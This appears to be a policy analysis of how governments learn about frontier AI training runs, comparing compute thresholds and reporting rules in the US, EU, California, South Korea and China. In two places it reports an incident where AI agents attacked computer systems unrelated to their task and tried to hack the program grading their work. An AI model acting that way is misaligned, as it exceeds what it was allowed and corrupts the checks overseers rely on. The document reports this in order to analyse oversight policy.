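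By 2024, researchers had a clearer idea of which input to watch. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared compute with the other ingredients of AI on four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable: outsiders can find it | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable: an owner can deny it to others | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
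| Quantifiable: officials can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated: few suppliers provide it | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power. It is also measurable, since officials can count the chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is concentrated because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML produces. These three properties are enough for government awareness. Governments can also withhold chips, but that matters mainly if they want to restrict who can train AI.

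Kolt and colleagues proposed two channels through which developers would report information. Developers would share their risk assessments, safety incidents and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other participating developers. They would share commercially sensitive details only with governments, including information on "current and upcoming training runs". For each run, the developer would describe the model's design, compute, data and training methods, which is far more detail than basic awareness requires. Kolt and colleagues did not specify how long before or after a model's release a developer should report.

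The three papers had authors who worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, respectively. Those developers would have to do the reporting themselves, so the papers are not simply attempts to burden someone else. But a large developer may prefer rules that it can meet more easily than its smaller rivals can.

### Harm and high spending

The evidence for the first premise is stronger on models' abilities than on the damage they have caused. Claude Mythos Preview wrote 181 working attacks on Firefox in Anthropic's tests. In the incident involving Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that they also tried to hack the program grading their work.

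Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned with human intentions, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an event would be unprecedented, and the prediction comes from the head of a company that sells AI. The Bank of England, which doesn't have the same commercial interest, reaches a milder conclusion in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It finds that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control, and that AI is making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to the financial system.

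Some researchers think the debate exaggerates how unusual AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the view that AI is a normal technology and contrast it with *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. They stress that "normal" does not mean predictable, so someone who agrees with them may expect less harm but would still have a reason to collect information.

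The second premise holds for a small group of companies as a whole, but not for their ranking within the group. GPT-5 slightly outscored Grok 4 with perhaps a seventh of the training compute, and Anthropic stayed at the frontier in 2025 while spending less than half as much as OpenAI on compute. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei says America's frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The biggest spender in a given year may well not be the first to reach a given capability.

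Companies outside the top five or six spenders have tended to follow them. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 matched earlier American models rather than introducing a new capability. Sastry and colleagues point out that the first teams to reproduce GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. A government that watched the top spenders would probably have seen most new general capabilities where they first appeared.

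### What outsiders can see

Frontier projects are certainly few, and Epoch AI's estimates of computing power cover only five leading developers.

How hard AI computing clusters are to hide depends on what a government is looking for. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. A company building on this scale needs permits, a power supply and a very large building. It could put the chips underground, but nobody had shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer.

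Officials can find a large data center without learning what is being trained there. At the same power per chip, the 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would draw about 41 megawatts, or 4% of the power of a one-gigawatt site. From outside, officials couldn't distinguish that run from the site's other work. They also might not know whose run it was, because most AI development takes place on rented chips.

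The third premise is therefore only half right, because the money and the buildings are easy to see but the training projects are not. This weakens the claim that governments could watch for themselves and strengthens the case for reporting. Officials can use public evidence to identify which companies to ask, but only those companies and, to some extent, their cloud providers can tell them what the companies are training.

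### How much time notice would give

Political institutions move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Notice helps them only if it comes early enough for them to use.

If a developer reports a training run on the day it begins and pretraining takes 90 days, officials have three months before pretraining ends, and somewhat longer before reinforcement learning and testing are complete. They may then have a few more months before a rival catches up. That is too little time for most legislation, but enough to arrange tests, get security clearances for specialist staff and warn the operators of important computer systems. A company's contracts for chips and data centres could give officials a further year or more of notice, although they reveal little about any particular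 model.

Early notice would tell officials when to expect a more capable model, but not what it will be able to do. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so its developer would have had no reason to mention that skill in a report at the start of training. Training schedules also change. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. A government that had asked for only one report, in October, would have had the wrong date by December.

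The fourth premise survives in a limited form. Notice buys months, and officials would need updates during training to make good use of them.

### What reporting would cost

Nobody has published a good estimate of what it would cost a developer to report its training projects. Suppose a company employed 20 people solely to do this, at $500,000 a year each. That would cost $10 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every two and a quarter hours in the third quarter of 2026.

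The same team would be a heavy burden for smaller developers. It would cost about 7% of what MiniMax spends on research compute each year, and more than three times what it cost to train *Olmo 3*. The fifth premise is very likely true of the largest developers but could easily be false of universities and small companies, which is a good reason to exempt them.

Besides taking staff time, reporting can expose trade secrets, damage a developer's reputation and increase its exposure to lawsuits, according to Kolt and colleagues. They also warn that requiring companies to hand over safety test results could discourage rigorous testing. A duty to report that a run exists avoids this problem, because a company can't escape it by learning less about its model. But leaks remain a danger even with short reports, since a rival would like to know the size and timing of a run.

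### Reasons that don't depend on predicting danger

Someone who doubts that AI will cause a disaster may still want governments to know more about frontier projects.

Investors already have a right to some of this information. The law made Anthropic publish its accounts to protect people who might buy its shares. Safety officials can read the filing too, but it covers costs and contracts, not which models are in training, and a company that never offers shares to the public doesn't have to file one. Investors can avoid the risk by not buying the shares, so it is odd that the law makes a company publish its compute bill to protect them but may not make it tell officials what the compute is for to protect everyone else.

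Another reason is that forecasts have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
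| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who most underestimated AI progress, as was the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. They may have done well because they could see their own companies' unreleased models, which would suggest that a government with similar information could forecast better. But the reason could also be that people who sell AI tend to be optimistic about it, and optimists do well in any period of fast progress.

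These results cover a short period and forecasts that Todd chose, and not every expectation about AI was too low. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on total output and employment so far, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Errors in capability forecasts matter most here, because a government that relies on those forecasts is likely to prepare too late.

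Financial regulators have a separate reason to be interested. The Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is now more likely to spread to others. It expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

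If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips it leases from Google, the losses would reach firms such as Broadcom that don't train frontier models. To judge that risk, a regulator needs to know who has promised to pay whom and whether demand for AI is likely to cover the payments. It doesn't need to know the size of a training run in FLOP, let alone the training recipe. Concern about debt therefore supports a duty to report contracts and guarantees more than a duty to report models.

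### Four objections

Critics of spending-based rules can reasonably say that cost is a poor measure of danger. A company could spend $500 million on a harmless model that generates videos, and much less on one that is very good at hacking. Sastry and colleagues consider compute a good rough guide to risk for general-purpose frontier models, but not for some specialised ones. The objection is strongest against rules that restrict a model because of its cost. It is weaker when governments use cost only to decide which companies must answer questions, because a mistake then leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

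Companies in other industries spend as much or more without having to tell a safety regulator; a retailer, for example, can put billions of dollars into new warehouses. High spending therefore can't justify a reporting duty by itself, and the argument above also requires Premise 1 to be true. Governments often want to know in advance about new products that could harm people who never chose to use them. Kolt and colleagues observe that aviation regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. The comparison is imperfect because aviation inspectors can learn what to look for from long records of accidents, and their powers go well beyond awareness.

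Cheap models can also do harm, which is a harder problem for the argument. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for general models. A run of that size would cost about $140,000 at the price in the earlier worked example, so thousands of laboratories could afford one without appearing on a list of the biggest spenders.

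The cost of reproducing a general-purpose model's capabilities falls quickly, so today's most expensive models show what cheap ones will do in a year or two. A government that learned of a new hacking ability at a frontier developer could start strengthening its defences before everyone had it. This reasoning fails for specialised biological models, whose abilities may never appear at the frontier first, so governments need a different way to find those.

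A government can do a great deal without giving orders to a developer, which answers the last objection, that knowledge changes little without the power to act on it. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that a surge in research on computer attacks might lead a government to spend more on computer defence. Kolt and colleagues imagine national security experts proposing extra tests after a worrying report. Legislators who know what companies are doing can also write better laws.

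Government awareness requires officials who can understand the information they receive. Kolt and colleagues say that the agency involved needs good information security, technical expertise, the authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They say governments still have to develop these abilities. A report that goes unread because an office has no technical staff creates a risk of leaks and no benefit.

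### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Amodei wants much more than awareness. In November 2026, he set out five principles for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as the minimum for an effective law, and Stanton reports the details:

| Principle | What it would require | Power it would give |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Awareness |
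| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, with a government power to block training, internal use or release | Oversight, close to licensing |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's | Inspection |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to improve later ones | Direct restriction |
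| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Direct restriction |

The first principle is closest to the argument from spending, because it applies when training starts rather than when a product goes on sale. But it would have companies share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". If companies could share it with evaluators only, the government might still not know that a project existed.

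The third principle has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators and has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on later ones. Amodei nevertheless argues that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, because one careless company could put the public at risk.

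These plans have critics on both sides. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, that they have been received coldly outside Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, sees commercial reasons behind the talk of slowing down, since a costly race to build the biggest models may not appeal to investors or customers. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation to suit itself. A commercial motive is a reason to check the details of his proposals, but it does not affect whether the five premises are true.

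Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to go further on frontier AI, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans in Congress have done little to restrict AI development. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto would require Republican votes, and Cohen thinks an override is possible but unlikely.

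## What do governments already require developers to tell them?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department began requiring developers to report the largest AI training runs before they finished. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement just under a year later, in January 2025. American developers now have no general duty to tell federal officials what they are training. Most remaining rules, in the United States and abroad, apply later, when a company is about to release a model or after something has gone wrong. Officials who first learn of a model at that stage have lost months they could have used to prepare.

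### Before training starts

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president collect information from industry for national defence. It covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The White House text told the Commerce Department to make these companies report, on an ongoing basis:

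- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held each model's parameters, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws

The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for biological models, until the department set its own definitions.

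Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast connections between them and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The 32,000 chips in the earlier worked example could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days but would form a cluster only about a third of the reportable size, so officials would have learned of that run from the developer's report but not from the list of clusters.

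The order separately required the department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. The companies would have to disclose at least the customer's identity and that the training run existed.

The department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system, which its Bureau of Industry and Security would run. As set out in the Federal Register (2024), the system would have worked like this:

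1. Four times a year, a company would email the bureau about any run above 10²⁶ operations, or any reportable cluster, that was under way or planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau would reply with questions about training plans, security, test results and other risks.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and then seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

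A notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15, so officials could have heard about a run six months before it began. But a company that decided on April 16 to start a 90-day run immediately could have waited until July 15 to report it, when pretraining would already have ended. This would have been rare, because few companies could find 32,000 chips at a day's notice. Regular updates would have been more useful for catching delays like Anthropic's recent one, if the run was above the threshold.

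The bureau estimated that the new survey would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or eight weeks of one person's work. At the salary of $500,000 assumed earlier for reporting staff, each company would pay about $83,000 a year.

CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, said quarterly reports would be too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days to answer questions. It added that the bureau would struggle to review so much information quickly. The official estimate of the hours needed could well be too low, because security specialists and lawyers would have to check the answers. But even ten times the estimated hours would cost a company less than $1 million a year.

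The department promised to keep the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires. The proposal set no fine of its own, but the act makes wilfully refusing to provide information a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial next to the cost of a frontier training run, so the threat of prison would have mattered more.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, along with dozens of others, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Commerce Department had not yet finalized its proposal. Congress had never passed a law requiring these reports, so a new president could end the requirement by revoking the order.

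### During training

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing that level or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training.

According to the act's preamble, developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore ask them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run begins.

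Suppose a developer spreads 10²⁶ FLOP evenly over 90 days, so the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 9. If the developer knew the size of the run at the start, its notice to the Commission would be due by day 14. Even if it had not expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the notice would be due by day 23, with 67 days of training left. For a run that only just exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that underestimated the total might not have to notify the Commission until after training had finished.

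The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to include the experiments behind the model or the company's research spending. Officials would still learn from it that a large model was coming, who was building it and roughly how much compute it involved.

The act applies to models that companies place on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before that point, which could weaken this duty. A developer that planned to sell its model in Europe would struggle to use the exemption to avoid notifying the Commission, because the act specifically calls for notice once the developer knows the model will pass the threshold. A company training a model purely for its own researchers would have a stronger case for being exempt.

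South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also uses a compute threshold. Developers of the most advanced systems above 10²⁶ FLOP must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. But the act counts compute already used, so it doesn't require developers to tell the ministry about a planned run. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

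Under a voluntary arrangement that Trump ordered in June 2026, developers in the United States can ask federal officials whether a model still under development is advanced enough for a government review. Officials could learn of a project this way during training, but only if the developer approached them.

### Before release

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly concerns access to models that are nearly ready for release. It told agencies to design a classified test of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.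 The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence, so a company that declines breaks no rule. Refusing may still carry risks, since ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this arrangement as closely mirroring Biden's. Both give the government a look at a model before its public release, but Biden's order required companies to disclose their training plans, whereas Trump's invites them to share a model they have already built.

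Agencies finished the detailed framework at the start of August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it excludes open-weight models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It also provides for secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. People familiar with White House meetings told Axios that officials had encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, not early versions. The government would therefore get a reliable picture of the finished model but little notice before its release.

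Outsiders know about the framework mostly through leaks. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the threshold for covered models but not the framework. The White House still decided to show the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the text. On October 30, the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

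In May, before the June order, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation to test models, and no British law requires them to report a training run. Successive governments have discussed a law on the most powerful models, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

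California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a "transparency report" before deploying a new or substantially changed model. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the report's contents, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

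Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how outsiders took part. They must also publish a framework explaining how they manage those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Developers don't have to state in the transparency report how much compute they used to train the model, when training began or what the project cost. Californian officials therefore couldn't work out, even from all the reports together, how many large training runs took place in the state that year.

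Under another part of the law, officials can learn about a model the public hasn't heard of. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They normally do so every three months. If a company finishes a model in January and uses it for its own research, the office might hear about it by April, even if it isn't released publicly until June. A model still in pretraining would probably not appear in these summaries, because nobody at the company would be using it yet.

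California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1% of the $140 million price of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in the worked example.

New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty once it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Frontier developers will have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model.

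Under rules in force since August 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the regulator examines the model's training data and its answers to test questions, paying close attention to political content. It can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

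The Chinese rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A developer could therefore train a very large model for its own use without filing anything. Officials may learn of such projects in other ways, but these rules give them no right to advance notice.

### After release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must state the computational resources used in training (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. It must also describe the model's design, training data and test results.

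The Commission has also been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, with about $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025, the maximum would be about $135 million. That is nearly the cost of the training run in the worked example, and a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

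Before August, the Commission was in a weaker position and obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos model by negotiation. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed the agreement on June 1, about two months after the model's launch. Officials in Washington and Brussels were already worried about the model by then.

Some American states will also regularly collect information about companies, whether or not they are releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and the state has already opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Registration identifies the companies large enough to fall under the law, but not their current training runs.

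Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 in response to opposition, according to an analysis by a State Assembly committee.

At the federal level, audits are voluntary. Six companies signed an accord with Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House announced the deadlines in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of the year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are each to form a team that monitors model safety,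 hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. None of these steps involves telling the government about a training run, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Only after an incident

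Some rules require a report only when something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Mayer Brown, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

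- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury

According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

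These definitions leave out some serious events. In the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, but nobody was hurt, so the categories that require death, injury or catastrophic harm would not apply. The agents also tried to hack the program grading their work. That might count as deception, but only if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI itself would judge that first. California could therefore have no right to a report on the incident, even though it led the company to pause part of its training.

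New York will require faster reports than California in most cases. Large developers will have 72 hours to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and they could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The two-day deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

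An incident report can reveal a project that officials knew nothing about, even one still in training. But it arrives too late to help prevent the incident, and officials won't receive one from a project that has no incidents.

### Who has a right to know before training ends?

The main rules differ widely in how early they inform officials:

| Rule | When officials must first hear of a model | Status in December 2026 |
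|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and the proposed quarterly reports | Up to six months before training | Order revoked in January 2025, proposal never final |
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of the developer knowing the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | After training passes 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | In a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, or in the report published before release | In force since January 2026 |
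| China's filing rules | Before a public launch | In force since August 2023 |
| US framework of 2026 | Never, unless the developer volunteers | Final since August 2026, unpublished |
| New York's RAISE Act | In the report published before or at release | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Among these governments, only the European Union now has a clear legal right to learn of a large training run before it finishes. That right covers models meant for the European market and is narrower than the one the United States gave up. The US Commerce Department would have received companies' plans, security arrangements and test results, and the locations of their largest clusters. Developers must tell the European Commission that a particular model will pass a threshold, and the Commission can then request more detail.

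The European notification requirement applies to individual models rather than to a whole training project. A company can spend billions of dollars on experiments without notifying the Commission, as long as no single model passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

The largest frontier developers are American, which makes the difference between EU and US rules especially odd. If OpenAI begins a 10²⁶ FLOP training run for a model it plans to sell in Europe, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it has no general duty to tell the US government about it.

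## Which trigger should decide who must report?

Under the European rules, a developer must notify the Commission if it expects training its model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that threshold, it normally doesn't have to. California and South Korea set the threshold at 10²⁶, and California adds a revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds growing agreement on what frontier developers should have to do, but there is much less agreement on which developers the rules should cover.

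A trigger is the condition that brings a company under a rule. If the trigger is badly chosen, officials may not learn about a project they should know about.

### Four things a law can measure

| Trigger | What it measures | When a developer knows the figure | How a fixed number ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per model | Computation used to train one model | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | More developers can afford to exceed it, but capable models need less compute and can stay below it |
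| Dollars per model | Price of that computation | Before training, if the law says which prices to use | Larger and more capable models stay below it |
| Company revenue | Commercial size | After the year ends | More companies exceed it as sales grow |
| Company research spending | Money going into all model development | In the budget, then in the accounts | More companies exceed it as budgets grow |

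Suppose methods improve sixfold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, as in the earlier examples. In two years, the price of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would fall from $14 million to about $6 million, so more companies could afford one. The run would also match the results of a 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP run today, which is not far below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore cover more developers over time, but the models below it would also become more capable.

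A fixed dollar threshold goes out of date faster than a fixed compute threshold. At the earlier example's prices, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today and would buy 1.6 × 10²⁶ in two years. With better training methods, that later run would match one that takes nearly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. A dollar threshold would exempt small companies from reporting for longer, but it would also start missing capable models earlier.

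Revenue shows how easily a company could bear the cost of a rule, but gives little indication of what it is building. A laboratory could train models for years before selling anything. According to National Law Review, SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. If a company's revenue first passes $500 million during 2027, it won't count as a large developer until 2028.

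Research spending comes closest to measuring the whole training project, including experiments and abandoned models. A company also sets much of its research budget before it starts a training run. But deciding which spending counts is difficult, especially at a company such as Meta that also uses AI to choose advertisements.

Legislators can review thresholds as they become outdated. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes, so a new threshold would need a new law.

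### The case for counting FLOP

A developer can estimate the FLOP of a large run before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider this one of the main advantages of a compute threshold. They also argue that models trained with more compute are generally more capable and so could do more harm if misused. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid a rule will usually end up with a weaker model. Because cost rises with FLOP, a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies.

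Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to danger. They want regulators to use it only as an initial filter:

1. The developer notifies the regulator of any model above the threshold.
2. The developer tests the model and assesses its risks.
3. The regulator uses the results, not the FLOP count, to decide which safeguards the model needs.

For a government that wants to know about a model before training ends, FLOP is a much more practical trigger than ability tests, number of users, or effective compute. Ability tests would be a better guide to a model's risks, and the other two might be. But officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet or count the users of an unreleased product. Effective compute requires an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of how fast that improves differ enormously.

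However, Heim and Koessler's advice on what to count is out of date. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later stages usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. Reinforcement learning has since come to use a much larger share of the compute in some projects. If Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the top of Epoch AI's range, counting only pretraining would miss half the total.

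They also point out that regulators could have good reasons to move a threshold either way. Better methods make smaller runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the models just above it prove harmless, or if the rule starts to burden small companies, regulators should raise it.

### The case against FLOP

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so she doubts anyone can pick the right number. When she wrote, no model in public use exceeded the American threshold. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private information from training data, already occurred in much smaller models.

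She also gives examples of small models beating large ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. But thresholds are set in FLOP, not parameters, and a small model can use as much compute as a large one if it is trained on more text, as Chinchilla was compared with Gopher. Better support for her argument comes from Mertens and colleagues, who found that some models were about 41 times as efficient as others even after accounting for developer and date.

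Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They see a threshold as a way to identify models that deserve a closer look, and think other rules can deal with toxic text or privacy. This is a good answer for a reporting law, but not for a law that restricts models.

Changes in training methods are a harder problem, because they can make the filter itself miss important models. In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind described several ways in which this could happen:

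- Reasoning training can add far more ability per FLOP than further pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. It probably needed less than a tenth as much additional training compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, although it also used more compute to answer each question.
- In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Most rules count only the student's training, so a developer could spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher and produce a capable student that falls below 10²⁵.
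- Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The EU counts this work, but Biden's order did not.
- Developers train separate reward models to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and existing rules leave out the compute for these too.

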